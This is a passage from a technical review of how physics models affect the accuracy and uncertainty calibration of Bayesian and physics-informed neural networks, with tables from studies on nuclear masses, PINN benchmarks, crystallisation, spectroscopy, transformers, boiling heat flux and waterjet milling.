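|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.72 | 20.12 ± 0.27 | 20.10 ± 0.38 | 19.13 ± 0.18 |
| B | 21.27 | 20.52 ± 1.01 | 20.84 ± 0.46 | 21.94 ± 0.81 |

The satellite data made the BNN more accurate at station A and slightly less accurate at B. The data-only network was overconfident at A, where its error was more than three standard deviations. The Gaussian process was closest at both stations, though two stations are far too few to rank the methods.

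### When the cheap predictions mislead

The network that learns the low-fidelity results has one fixed value for each weight, so the BNN treats its output as exact. Kerleguer, Cannamela and Garnier (2024), in *A Bayesian Neural Network Approach to Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Modeling*, tested what happens when that output is wrong. They also proposed replacing this network with a Gaussian process, giving the BNN several plausible values from it at each input, and combining the BNN's predictions.

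The table compares both methods with a Gaussian process fitted to the accurate results alone. The one-dimensional test used 100 approximate results, which covered either the whole range or all but the last quarter. The two-dimensional test used 25 noisy approximate results and 15 accurate ones. The pendulum test, in which a pendulum hung from a mass on a spring, used 100 approximate results and 20 accurate ones. The approximate results came from a simplified equation that is valid only for small angles.

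| Test | Method | $R^2$ | Coverage of 80% interval | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, full range | Accurate data only | 0.12 | 82% | 0.44 |
| | Meng and colleagues | 0.99 | 76% | 0.037 |
| | Kerleguer and colleagues | 0.99 | 88% | 0.083 |
| One-dimensional, last quarter missing | Accurate data only | 0.12 | 78% | 0.44 |
| | Meng and colleagues | 0.51 | 86% | 0.31 |
| | Kerleguer and colleagues | 0.93 | 78% | 0.084 |
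| Two-dimensional, noisy | Accurate data only | 0.73 | 68% | 0.50 |
| | Meng and colleagues | 0.27 | 57% | 1.9 |
| | Kerleguer and colleagues | 0.88 | 80% | 0.51 |
| Pendulum | Accurate data only | 0.93 | 81% | 0.154 |
| | Meng and colleagues | 0.54 | 88% | 0.859 |
| | Kerleguer and colleagues | 0.95 | 80% | 0.101 |

In the one-dimensional test, misleading inputs made the intervals of Meng and colleagues' method eight times wider, and the intervals kept a coverage of 86%, although one might expect such inputs to make the method overconfident. A likely reason is that Kerleguer and colleagues let the BNN estimate the noise level, so it could treat disagreements between the approximate and accurate results as noise. With the known noise level that Meng and colleagues assume, the BNN could not do this.

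That 86% is an average, so coverage could still have failed locally. Full coverage elsewhere and only 44% in the missing quarter would give the same figure. In the two-dimensional test, even the average coverage was low. The intervals were nearly four times as wide as the data-only ones but covered only 57% of the true values.

The small-angle physics did not cause the poor result in the pendulum test. The ordinary network reproduced the small-angle model's output with an $R^2$ of only 0.7, while the Gaussian process reached 0.98. Kerleguer and colleagues' hybrid used the same approximation and did slightly better than a Gaussian process trained on the accurate data alone. Its intervals were a third narrower at almost the same coverage. This is good evidence that approximate physics can sharpen predictions without making them overconfident, although the baseline was not a BNN.

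### Correcting the masses of atomic nuclei

Nuclear physicists have used Bayesian remainder models for over a decade. The liquid-drop formula treats a nucleus as a drop of fluid and calculates its binding energy from a few terms that represent effects such as surface tension and the electrical repulsion between protons. Its predictions vary smoothly with the numbers of protons and neutrons, so it misses the unusual stability of nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of either particle.

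Utama, Piekarewicz and Prosper (2015), in *Nuclear Mass Predictions for the Crustal Composition of Neutron Stars*, trained a BNN on the difference between measured and calculated masses:

$$M(Z,N) = M_{\mathrm{physics}}(Z,N) + \delta_w(Z,N),$$

where $Z$ is the number of protons and $N$ the number of neutrons. They applied the same correction to more detailed mass models and improved the predictions by about 40%.

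This remainder is small but fluctuates quickly, so measured nuclei provide little information about those many neutrons away. Utama and colleagues needed to extrapolate that far to predict which nuclei make up the outer crust of a neutron star. Most mass models predict that the deepest layer consists of krypton-118, which has 21 more neutrons than the heaviest krypton nucleus with a well-measured mass. A BNN's correction for a nucleus that far from the data depends mostly on its prior.

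Newly measured nuclei are a fair test because no model could have trained on them. The usual test set is 71 nuclei whose masses first appeared in the 2020 edition of the standard mass tables. *Conflation of Ensemble-Learned Nuclear Mass Models for Enhanced Precision* (2025) compares later remainder models, none described as a BNN. A Gaussian process had an RMSE of 0.26 MeV on test nuclei from the known range and 0.67 MeV on the new ones. A physics-informed network had errors of 0.122 and 0.191 MeV. *Validation and extrapolation of atomic mass with physics-informed fully connected neural network* (2025) reports that the error of one of its methods also rose, from 0.195 MeV in training to 0.416 MeV on new nuclei.

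These figures measure only accuracy, but they indicate how much the intervals must widen. Assuming Gaussian errors, 90% intervals calibrated to the familiar nuclei would have covered about 48% of the new ones for the Gaussian process and about 71% for the physics-informed network.

Models can retain part of their advantage farther from the training data. *Nuclear Mass Predictions Using a Neural Network* (2025) trained a remainder model on old editions of the mass tables and found that it still improved on the physics model for nuclei measured decades later. Predictions beyond the measured range can't be tested against data, so *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026), which keeps a fixed liquid-drop formula and learns the remainder, compares its most distant predictions with those of another theoretical model, though the two could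 agree merely because both are wrong in the same way.

*Beyond Constant Error* (2026) does examine coverage, but it combines the predictions of several mass models by Bayesian inference, without a neural network. It compares an error band of constant width with one that can vary. The two bands were similar for nuclei with an even number of neutrons. For odd numbers, the models deviated strongly from experiment, probably because they lack some of the relevant physics. The variable band widened where the models disagreed. A remainder BNN could represent this too, but only if its prior or noise model allowed the error to differ between odd and even nuclei.

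### The uncertainty that fixed physics leaves out

A hybrid usually runs its physics model with one setting of the parameters, so the physics contributes nothing to the spread of predictions. If a parameter $\phi$ is actually uncertain, the variance of a remainder model is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[r_w(x)] + \Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}\Big)^2\mathrm{Var}[\phi] + 2\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi, r_w(x)\big].$$

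With $\phi$ fixed, the model's predictive uncertainty includes only the first term. This matters little near the readings, because the remainder compensates for a wrong parameter and the last two terms largely cancel the extra spread. Away from the readings, the covariance shrinks but the parameter's uncertainty remains. For a 20-degree pendulum swing, a 1% uncertainty in the period produces an uncertainty of 5.3 degrees in the mid-swing angle after 25.5 seconds. A wide prior on the remainder could cover errors of that size, but the modeller would have to anticipate them.

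In Kerleguer and colleagues' one-dimensional test, passing only the average low-fidelity prediction to the BNN made the intervals too narrow and reduced accuracy. Passing several plausible values improved both, but this approach still needs a realistic estimate of the low-fidelity model's uncertainty. In the pendulum test, the Gaussian process that learned the low-fidelity results produced intervals that were themselves too narrow, with a coverage of 69%.

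Parameter uncertainty also does not account for missing physics. Oddiraju and colleagues attribute the uncertainty in their hybrid model mainly to the embedded network, so the model's intervals do not separately account for the propeller solver's error in thrust. Sampling the network's weights more thoroughly would not change this, because every sample passes through the same solver.

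## How wrong can the physics be before it reduces accuracy?

Most experiments so far used one physics model with one fixed error, so they cannot show how large the error must be before the physics reduces accuracy. Five recent studies vary the error, the weight on the physics or the amount of data, but none uses a BNN with a physics-informed prior. Four use mainly ordinary networks and one uses a linear model, so their results mostly concern accuracy. One of the five also measures the coverage of a B-PINN.

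### When the error is simpler than the solution

In *When Does Cheap Physics Help?* (2026), Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli calculate how many accurate readings a cheap, biased simulation can save. They compare learning a solution $u$ directly with a remainder model, which learns only the discrepancy $u - u_{\mathrm{cheap}}$. Both approaches use kernel regression, a smoothing method that behaves like a very wide network. For a target function $f$ and $N$ accurate readings, its expected squared error is at most

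$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\|f\|^2 + \frac{C\sigma^2}{N}\,\eta^{-\gamma},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the smoothing, $\sigma$ the noise and $C$ a constant. The norm $\|f\|$ measures complexity and is larger for functions that are large or change sharply. The exponent $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother problems. Stronger smoothing raises the bias (the first term) and lowers the variance (the second). With the best $\eta$, the number of readings required for a given accuracy is proportional to $\|f\|^{2\gamma}$. Learning the discrepancy instead of the solution therefore multiplies that number by

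$$\kappa^{2\gamma}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|u-u_{\mathrm{cheap}}\|}{\|u\|}.$$

The approximate model reduces the number of readings needed when $\kappa$ is below 1, that is, when its error is simpler than the solution. In the kernel calculations of Imanov and colleagues, $\gamma$ is about 1/4, so the number of readings needed is multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. If an approximate model overestimates the solution by 10% everywhere, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and this factor is 0.32, so about a third of the readings are enough.

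An error of the same size can increase the number of readings needed if it is concentrated at a sharp front. Suppose the true velocity drops from 1 to −1 at a very sharp front in a domain of length 2, and the approximate model puts the front 0.005 too far to one side. The typical error is again 10% of the solution's typical size, but the discrepancy is a narrow spike with two edges, each as steep as the front. If complexity is measured by slope, $\kappa$ is $\sqrt2$, and learning the discrepancy takes 19% more readings than learning the solution without the approximate model.

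*Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data* (2024) had already said that methods combining low-fidelity and accurate results implicitly assume a simple discrepancy. The new formula also estimates the saving, which is modest. With $\gamma = 1/4$, a tenfold saving requires a $\kappa$ of 0.01. The formula comes from a worst-case bound, and exact calculations for the same kernel method gave smaller savings.

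### A benchmark of cheap and accurate solvers

Imanov and colleagues then tested the idea on PINNs for four equations. Cheap solvers, 200 to 3,200 times faster than the accurate ones, supplied 64 approximate solutions for different values of a physical parameter such as viscosity. The networks also received 2 to 16 accurate solutions and the exact equation. The main model has a gate:

$$f(z) = a(z)\,\rho(z)\,u_{\mathrm{cheap}}(z) + r(z).$$

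The gate $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $\rho$ rescales the approximate solution, and $r$ is a learned remainder. All three can vary with the input $z$, so the model can rely on the approximate solution for some inputs and ignore it for others.

The table shows how many times more high-fidelity solutions an ordinary PINN, trained without low-fidelity ones, needed to match a gated PINN trained on two high-fidelity solutions. The estimates of $\kappa$ compare the slopes of the discrepancy with those of the solution.

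| Setting | Error of cheap solver | Estimated κ | Predicted saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, coarse grid | 6.2% | 0.018 | 7.5× | 8.0× |
| Burgers, coarse grid | 14.8% | 0.07 | 3.8× | 4.0× |
| Navier–Stokes, coarse grid | 25.4% | 0.12 | 2.9× | 3.0× |
| Diffusion, simplified conductivity | 38.8% | 0.52 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Allen–Cahn (phase separation), coarse grid and time steps | 36.2% | 0.60 | 1.3× | 1.3× |

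The predictions match closely, but this is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. Ranking the settings by the size of the approximate solver's error gives almost the same order as ranking them by $\kappa$, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of the error's size from that of its shape. Some values of $\kappa$ are also surprisingly low. The coarse grid for Burgers' equation has only 32 cells and blurs the steep front, which should make the relative error in the slopes larger than the 14.8% error in velocity, yet it is half as large.

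Both networks in this comparison used the exact equation. In a separate test without the equation, a network trained on eight accurate solutions had errors between 8.5% and 18.3%. Adding approximate solutions divided the error by 4.7 for coarse-grid diffusion and by 2.0 for diffusion with simplified conductivity, with the other settings in between. Even an approximate model with an error of 39% therefore halved the error of a network trained on accurate data alone.

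### Corrupting the cheap solutions

Imanov and colleagues made the approximate physics misleading by adding a false wavy pattern to it. The table gives the networks' errors with eight accurate solutions as the pattern's amplitude, measured in standard deviations of the solution, increases. The residual network is a remainder model without a gate.

| Problem and network | No corruption | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
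|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, no cheap solutions | 2.84% | 2.84% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| Burgers, residual | 1.28% | 3.42% | 6.85% | 14.20% |
| Burgers, gated | 0.86% | 1.75% | 2.70% | 2.89% |
| Diffusion, no cheap solutions | 3.15% | 3.15% | 3.15% | 3.15% |
| Diffusion, residual | 0.85% | 2.92% | 6.40% | 14.10% |
| Diffusion, gated | 0.58% | 1.62% | 2.85% | 3.18% |

On Burgers' equation, the residual network's error rose from 1.28% to 14.20%, five times the error of a network that ignored the approximate solutions. Interpolating between the columns gives equal errors for the two networks at an amplitude of about 0.36 for Burgers' equation and 0.53 for diffusion.

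The gated network ended at 2.89%, almost the same as without the approximate solutions, because its average gate value had fallen from 0.86 to 0.04. It could learn to ignore the false pattern because the accurate solutions and the exact equation both contradicted it. A network with fewer readings and a wrong equation would have less evidence for closing the gate.

### Covering a whole solution

The benchmark also measured coverage at a nominal level of 90%. Whole-field coverage counts a test case as a success only if the stated band contains the true solution at every point. The two Bayesian methods were a B-PINN sampled with HMC and a Gaussian process combining results that take little compute with accurate ones.

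| Method | Whole-field coverage | Coverage of single points | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PINN | 28.0% | 80.8% | 0.39 |
| Deep ensemble | 37.5% | 84.2% | 0.44 |
| Gaussian process | 42.5% | 86.5% | 0.52 |
| Ensemble with conformal adjustment | 92.5% | 99.2% | 0.85 |

The B-PINN's 28% is low partly because whole-field coverage is a much stricter standard than ordinary coverage. If a solution behaved like six independent regions, each covered 80.8% of the time, the band would contain all six in $0.808^6 = 28\%$ of cases. Even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals for single points would reach only $0.9^6 = 53\%$. By this rough estimate, more than half of the shortfall comes from the stricter standard and the rest from overconfidence.

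Wrong physics probably didn't cause that overconfidence, since a standard B-PINN on this benchmark uses the exact equation. Poor sampling is a more likely cause, because the network had only three layers of 32 units and HMC drew only a few hundred samples. The conformal adjustment, which rescales the bands using 20 more accurate solutions, corrected their coverage but nearly doubled their width.

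### Too much weight on a wrong solubility

Lowering $\lambda$, the weight on violations of the equations, can also limit the damage from wrong physics. Nai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, varied $\lambda$ in simulations of paracetamol crystals growing from a cooling solution. Their equations describe crystal growth, and their recurrent network, which is not Bayesian, predicts the concentration of the solution and four measures of the crystals over 500 minutes.

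In the test with wrong physics, the solubility in the equations differed by 10% from the solubility underlying the data. An error of this size can cause a much larger error in the excess of dissolved paracetamol that makes crystals grow. If the liquid holds 0.30 grams of paracetamol per gram of solvent and the solubility is 0.27, the excess is 0.03, and raising the solubility by 10% reduces it to 0.003. The network could compensate by adjusting six other constants in the equations, but it could not adjust the solubility.

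Nai and colleagues trained on 5 to 60 runs with different temperature profiles and tried weights $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1,000. With 10 runs or fewer, all versions had similar errors. With 60 runs, $\lambda$ between 1 and 10 worked best, bringing the mean squared error below $10^{-4}$, less than a tenth of the error without physics. Above 10, the error rose, and at 1,000 the predicted concentrations visibly departed from the test data. Even then, they were more accurate than those obtained by solving the wrong equations directly with the reference constants. This pattern fits the bias-variance trade-off that Otchere and Shields derived.

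The physics helped with 60 training runs but not with 10, which is surprising because a prior should matter most when data are few. A likely reason is that the runs were free of noise and had a reading every minute, so each one already showed in detail what the equations imply for its own temperature profile. If training applied the equations only to those profiles, the network would have learned little about new ones until the training set included enough variety.

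A second experiment, apparently with the correct solubility, supports this explanation. Nai and colleagues gave the network only the first and last readings of ten runs. Without physics, its prediction was an arbitrary smooth curve between them. With a physics weight of about 10,000, it recovered the unobserved course of the crystallisation. This was the best weight, and it was at least a thousand times higher than the best weight with the wrong solubility. The second experiment had fewer readings and better physics, and either change would raise the best weight in the one-angle calculation. At an extreme weight of $10^{10}$, the network satisfied the equations trivially, with constants under which almost nothing happens.

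The study fixed the network's settings in advance, so a better-tuned data-only network might narrow the gap. The results are still good evidence that a wrong equation can improve accuracy if its weight is moderate.

### Wrong equations against no equation

*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* compares correct, missing, wrong and corrected physics on four problems, including the cavity flow mentioned earlier. The corrected physics adds a learned term to a wrong equation. The networks are not Bayesian, and they predict a whole solution from an input such as a starting condition or a load. The table gives average errors relative to the size of the true solution.

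| Problem and mistake | Correct physics | No physics | Wrong physics | Corrected physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with a reaction, wrong reaction term | 0.09% | 0.36% | 161% | 0.19% |
| Burgers, extra cubic term | 0.79% | 2.07% | 14.23% | 0.99% |
| Burgers, fluid's own transport omitted | 0.79% | 2.07% | 7.98% | 1.01% |
| Burgers, viscosity omitted | 0.79% | 2.07% | 6.64% | 0.95% |
| Cavity flow, constant viscosity (horizontal velocity) | 0.66% | 1.77% | 22.09% | 0.82% |
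| Rubber-like beam, linear elasticity | 0.05% | 0.42% | 1.15% | 0.21% |

The wrong equation was worse than no equation in all six cases, by factors from about 3 to more than 400. The factor was largest in the reaction problem, where the wrong equation left out a multiplication by the concentration. Because the concentrations were well below 1, the wrong reaction term was several times too large.

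Networks using the corrected equation had roughly half the error of the data-only network in every row. An approximate equation therefore contained useful information even where enforcing it greatly reduced accuracy. But on Burgers' equation, the learned terms were still off by 19% to 25%.

These results do not contradict the crystallisation study. The operator-learning study did not vary the weight on the wrong equation, so it does not show whether a small weight would have helped. It also had plenty of data, with 2,000 training cases for Burgers' equation, so the physics could add less.

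### An office where physics added little

Sound physics can also fail to improve accuracy. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) predicted the temperature of a student office 24 hours ahead. They compared a data-only recurrent network with four versions of a modular network, which estimates heat flows separately and combines them. Two of the four had a hard constraint that heating must never lower the temperature, and two had an extra training penalty. None of the networks was Bayesian. They trained each network 30 times on each of five amounts of data, from 7 to 300 days, and tested it on one month.

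The median effect of the physics rules on accuracy was zero, and the data-only network was generally more accurate. In a two-week example, the data-only network had a mean error of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.41 °C for the network with all the rules. A modular network had the lowest error, but results varied greatly with the random start. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the office's stable temperature was easy to learn from data, which would have left the physics little to improve.

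The rules had a larger effect on how the models responded to heating and cooling. The researchers changed the heating power and added up the errors in which the predicted temperature moved the wrong way, such as falling when heating increased. The hard constraint prevented these errors. The modular structure increased them with 7 days of data but reduced them with more. The data-only network's errors grew with more data, and in one example its prediction hardly changed with the heating power. A model that forecasts accurately on ordinary days can therefore still mislead a controller.

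The extra penalty made the responses worse in most cases. It rewarded the network for matching the measured ups and downs in temperature, which is a rule of thumb rather than a physical law. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) reports similar harm from a heuristic penalty in economic forecasting, where removing it improved predictions for many of the 23 countries studied.

### Data size, error size or error shape?

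For a hard constraint, data size and error size together determine the break-even point. Wang (2026), in *SPADE*, considers linear models in which a physical law forces some combinations of the parameters to be zero. If the law removes $m$ independent combinations and the truth violates it by $\delta$, enforcing the law reduces the expected squared error when

$$\delta^2 < \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

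With $m = 1$, this is the break-even condition for one angle with full trust in the physics. Quadrupling the number of readings halves the violation the model can tolerate. A law that removes ten unknowns can be about three times as wrong as one that removes a single unknown, because it leaves fewer unknowns to estimate from the data. In Wang's simulation with 80 readings and $m = 10$, the formula predicts a break-even point of 0.35. The measured error was 0.255 without the law. With the law, it was 0.084 when the law was exact, 0.256 at a violation of 0.4 and 0.771 at 0.8, so the actual break-even point was close to 0.4.

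The violation $\delta$ measures how errors in the physics affect the predictions, and this effect can differ greatly from the percentage error in a coefficient. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* found that the damage from a wrong coefficient depended on how sensitive the equation's solution was to it. The solubility example shows the same thing.

When a network can learn a correction, the shape of the error also matters. The two diffusion tests by Imanov and colleagues allow a rough comparison at similar accuracy. With the false wavy pattern, the residual network was about as accurate as the network that ignored the approximate solutions when those solutions were off by about 17% in total, assuming the true solution is a smooth dome. With the simplified conductivity, the two networks were still about equally accurate (2.95% for the residual network against 3.15%),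 even though the approximate solutions were off by 39%. The tolerable error was thus more than twice as large when it varied more smoothly.

The two break-even points are much closer together when measured by slopes, at a $\kappa$ of roughly 0.4 for the wavy pattern and 0.5 for the simplified conductivity. This supports $\kappa$ as a better guide than the size of the error. But both values are well below the theorem's threshold of 1. The theorem covers kernel regression, and for a trained network that also has to satisfy an equation, the discrepancy apparently has to be simpler before the approximate model improves accuracy.

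Work on Gaussian processes has moved in a similar direction. Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024), in *Characterising Harmful Data Sources When Constructing Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Models*, describe how earlier guidelines recommended ignoring a low-fidelity source unless it correlated strongly with the high-fidelity one. Their 2022 study found that a source with low overall accuracy can still help if it is often accurate locally. Standard test problems had not shown this because each low-fidelity model in them was equally accurate everywhere. The frictionless pendulum model is accurate only locally, since it is nearly right for the first swing and badly wrong after several.

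## Does added physics make the stated uncertainty more trustworthy?

Adding a physics model can lower a network's error but still leave its uncertainty intervals too narrow, so accuracy tests alone cannot show whether the intervals are more trustworthy. Few studies test this directly. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 machine-maintenance studies and found that the vast majority predict single values with no uncertainty. Very few of the rest examine whether physics improves the uncertainty estimates compared with a purely data-driven probabilistic model, and the review cites only two that do. Some studies in other fields make this comparison, and their results depend on how accurate the physics is and how the network estimates its uncertainty.

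### Constraints that are almost exact

Raman spectroscopy identifies molecules from the way their vibrations scatter light. CARS, a fast version, records the Raman signal mixed with a background that distorts the peaks. In *Uncertainty-aware Physics-informed Neural Networks for Robust CARS-to-Raman Signal Reconstruction*, Venkataramanan, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network, with and without physics, to separate the signal from the background. They used 1,600 simulated spectra for training and 400 for testing, then applied the networks to six measured spectra.

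The physics consisted of two penalties. The first enforced the Kramers–Kronig relation, which follows from the fact that an effect cannot come before its cause. Under this relation, the real and imaginary parts of $\chi$, a complex number describing the molecules' response to light, determine each other. The second penalty discouraged steep slopes in the background.

The Kramers–Kronig relation is exact for $\chi$, but the penalty applies it to what a detector records, which is the squared strength of the signal and the background $b$ together:

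$$|\chi+b|^2 = b^2 + 2b\,\mathrm{Re}(\chi) + |\chi|^2.$$

Subtracting $b^2$ leaves a multiple of the real part only where the background is steady and much stronger than the signal. The constraint is therefore a close approximation for many spectra, but not all. The smoothness penalty is a rule of thumb, but it suits the simulated backgrounds, which are smooth by construction.

Each table cell gives the score without physics, then with it. Calibration error is the gap between stated and observed coverage. Lower is better for both scores. Dropout estimates uncertainty by switching off random units and measuring how the prediction changes. A neural process is a network that learns to output a distribution over functions.

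| Method | NLL, simulated | Calibration error, simulated | NLL, measured | Calibration error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BNN | −1.19 → −1.27 | 0.076 → 0.049 | −0.69 → −0.72 | 0.172 → 0.160 |
| BNN in last layer only | −0.73 → −0.76 | 0.280 → 0.234 | −0.50 → −0.57 | 0.227 → 0.215 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.10 → −0.12 | 0.215 → 0.145 | 2.57 → 2.02 | 0.255 → 0.208 |
| Dropout | 1.16 → 2.09 | 0.213 → 0.278 | 3.09 → 3.53 | 0.278 → 0.242 |
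| Neural process | −1.18 → −1.19 | 0.114 → 0.104 | −0.91 → −1.01 | 0.168 → 0.131 |

On simulated spectra, adding physics reduced the full BNN's calibration error by about a third, far more than the variation between runs. On measured spectra, the reduction was only 0.012 while runs varied by 0.04 to 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance. A Gaussian process without physics had a calibration error of 0.087 on the measured spectra, lower than any network's, although six spectra are too few to rank methods. Adding the same physics helped the other methods but made dropout worse on three of the four scores.

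*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) builds linear physical laws, including a heat balance and Kirchhoff's voltage law, into a BNN. The networks with and without the laws were about equally accurate, and the intervals from both covered 99% of the test values. The laws reduced the average aleatoric uncertainty by 6% and the epistemic uncertainty by 8%. Accurate physics should narrow the intervals in this way without changing coverage, but these reductions are small compared with how much the uncertainty varied around its average.

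### Correct equations, overconfident networks

Correct physics is not enough to make intervals trustworthy. *Predictions with limited data* (Landgren and Taylor, 2025) found that B-PINNs were consistently overconfident even when given the true equation. The main test problem comes from theoretical physics and concerns a surface whose area measures quantum entanglement. The network received values of the solution near the ends of its range and had to fill in the middle using the equation. Observed coverage was below the stated level at every level on one of the solution's two branches, and at almost every level on the other. Predictions for two simpler equations were also overconfident.

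All three equations were the true ones, so incorrect physics did not cause the low coverage. Landgren and Taylor argue that apparent overconfidence is natural when strong constraints leave few possible solutions. This justifies narrow intervals, but they should still contain the true values at the stated rate. If an equation determines the answer and the network solves it well, the errors shrink along with the intervals, so low coverage means that the errors did not shrink enough.

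The way they trained the network is a more likely cause. Landgren and Taylor multiplied the KL term, which normally keeps the weight distributions from becoming too narrow, by $10^{-6}$. The one-angle example shows what such a factor $\kappa$ can do. With $n$ readings of noise variance $s^2$ and a prior scale of $t$, variational inference gives a variance $V$ with

$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{n}{\kappa s^2} + \frac{1}{t^2}.$$

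Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the exact posterior. With $\kappa = 10^{-6}$ and plenty of data, the stated standard deviation is a thousand times too small. The rest of Landgren and Taylor's objective is weighted squared errors rather than a true log-likelihood, so the size of the effect in their network may be quite different. For one equation, their network's prediction also drifted away from the true solution over time, even though training enforced the equation throughout.

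One study proposes a diagnostic that divides the local stiffness of the equation, meaning how strongly it resists a change in the prediction, by the predictive variance. A high value suggests that the confidence comes from the physics. But a wrong equation can be just as stiff as a correct one, so the ratio does not show whether the confidence is justified. The study also has no data-only baseline, so it cannot show whether the equation improved or worsened calibration.

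Other tests with exact equations also suggest that the inference method contributes to poor calibration. In *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), the 95% intervals of a variational B-PINN covered far too few true values, even though the true solution was a single smooth arch. The B-PINN in the benchmark by Imanov and colleagues was also overconfident. In *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Tan, Wang and McBeth (2025) instead used a network that learns the parameters of a distribution over its predictions. This network's coverage was closer to the stated level than that of B-PINNs.

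### Ageing transformers

The insulation in an electrical transformer ages twice as fast for every 6 °C rise in temperature, so predicting its life requires a good estimate of the temperature inside. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics*, estimated the oil temperature in a transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain over four days. Their B-PINN combined a heat-diffusion equation with measured temperatures. They scored it against a conventional numerical solution of the same equation, so the physics was exact for this test. They had checked that solution against fibre-optic sensors.

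The two baselines were an ordinary PINN and a PINN with dropout. Both contained the heat equation, so the comparison measures the value of the Bayesian weights rather than the physics. The table includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which, like NLL, rewards accuracy and well-judged uncertainty but penalises large errors less severely.

| | B-PINN | PINN with dropout |
|---|---|---|
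| Coverage | 32% | 71% |
| NLL | −0.48 | 1.96 |
| CRPS | 0.077 | 0.722 |
| Largest error in estimated ageing | 4% | 14% |

Ramirez and colleagues describe the B-PINN's uncertainty as well calibrated, but its coverage of 32% is hard to reconcile with that. They do not say what coverage the intervals were meant to have. If the intervals extend one standard deviation on either side of the prediction, they should cover about 68% of the true values, so the dropout network is nearly right and the B-PINN is badly overconfident. If the intended coverage is 90% or 95%, both are overconfident. The B-PINN still has much better NLL and CRPS because its predictions are more accurate, and its good NLL suggests that the true values outside its intervals were usually not far outside.

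Coverage also varied widely while the physics stayed the same. In runs with fewer starting values, the B-PINN covered 7% of true values with 10 units per layer, 35% with 50 and 46% with 100. Ramirez and colleagues warn that too many points enforcing the equation can outweigh the data and harm calibration, but their results are mixed. In the best configuration, doubling these points from 10,000 to 20,000 raised coverage from 32% to 42% but worsened the NLL from −0.48 to −0.05.

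### Rough formulas for boiling water

Water can cool a hot surface only up to a certain rate of heating, called the critical heat flux. Above that rate, the liquid film on the surface can dry out and the temperature jumps, which can damage the fuel in a nuclear reactor. Engineers estimate this limit with formulas fitted to experiments, such as the Biasi and Bowring correlations. Both are off by about 7% on average, but their worst errors exceed 170% and 600%, respectively.

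Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons for BNNs in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained variational BNNs and ensembles of 20 networks to predict either the heat flux or what remains after subtracting a formula's estimate from it. They trained on either 7,350 measurements or nine, and tested on about 900. Each cell gives the mean relative error, then the miscalibration area.

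| Method and training size | No physics | Biasi | Bowring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, 7,350 | 2.8%, 0.051 | 2.8%, 0.023 | 2.9%, 0.012 |
| BNN, 9 | 89.6%, 0.169 | 9.6%, 0.167 | 6.5%, 0.102 |
| Ensemble, 7,350 | 1.9%, 0.068 | 1.8%, 0.077 | 1.9%, 0.082 |
| Ensemble, 9 | 35.4%, 0.113 | 6.1%, 0.188 | 6.4%, 0.135 |

With plenty of data, the formulas hardly changed the BNN's accuracy but cut its miscalibration area by more than half. This is good evidence that approximate physics can improve a BNN's calibration, though the areas have no error bars. In the ensembles, the same formulas made calibration slightly worse.

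With nine measurements, the data-only BNN predicted nearly the same value for every test case, so it is a very weak baseline. Adding the Biasi formula cut its error to 9.6%, but the formula alone has an error of 6.9%, so combining it with the network made the predictions less accurate. The formulas are also based on many earlier experiments, so the hybrids drew on far more than nine measurements.

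Adding either formula made the nine-measurement ensemble about six times as accurate but worsened its calibration. Without physics, the ensemble overstated its uncertainty, and with either formula it was overconfident. The Biasi ensemble's stated standard deviation averaged 1.9%, while its root-mean-square error was 8.8%. The stated uncertainty was probably too small because all 20 networks added small, similar corrections to the same formula, so they agreed closely even where the formula was wrong. The BNNs kept a wider spread, 12% with Biasi and 15% with Bowring, compared with errors of 13% and 10%.

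### A milling formula that explains half the variation

The clearest case of physics harming calibration comes from abrasive waterjet milling, which removes metal with a high-pressure jet of water and grit. Grewe and Frochte (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints*, predicted the depth of cuts in a nickel alloy from the water pressure $p$, the speed $v$ at which the jet moves and the flow of grit $m$. Their physics model was

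$$\text{depth} = \frac{C\,p^{3/2}\,m^{\gamma}}{v\,(Ap+B)},$$

with $A$, $B$, $C$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the data. It captures the main trends, such as shallower cuts at higher speeds, but explains only about half the variance in depth.

Grewe and Frochte removed 25 of the dataset's 155 cuts as faulty. They compared a Gaussian process trained on the depths with a hybrid, a Gaussian process trained on the difference between the depths and the formula's predictions. The best version of each was about equally accurate, with an RMSE of 0.41 mm for the data-only process and 0.43 mm for the hybrid, but their coverage differed much more.

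| Stated level | Data-only coverage | Hybrid coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 37% |
| 80% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 95% | 92% | 82% |

The 90% intervals of the data-only process were 1.04 mm wide on average. Splitting the cuts by depth shows where the hybrid failed:

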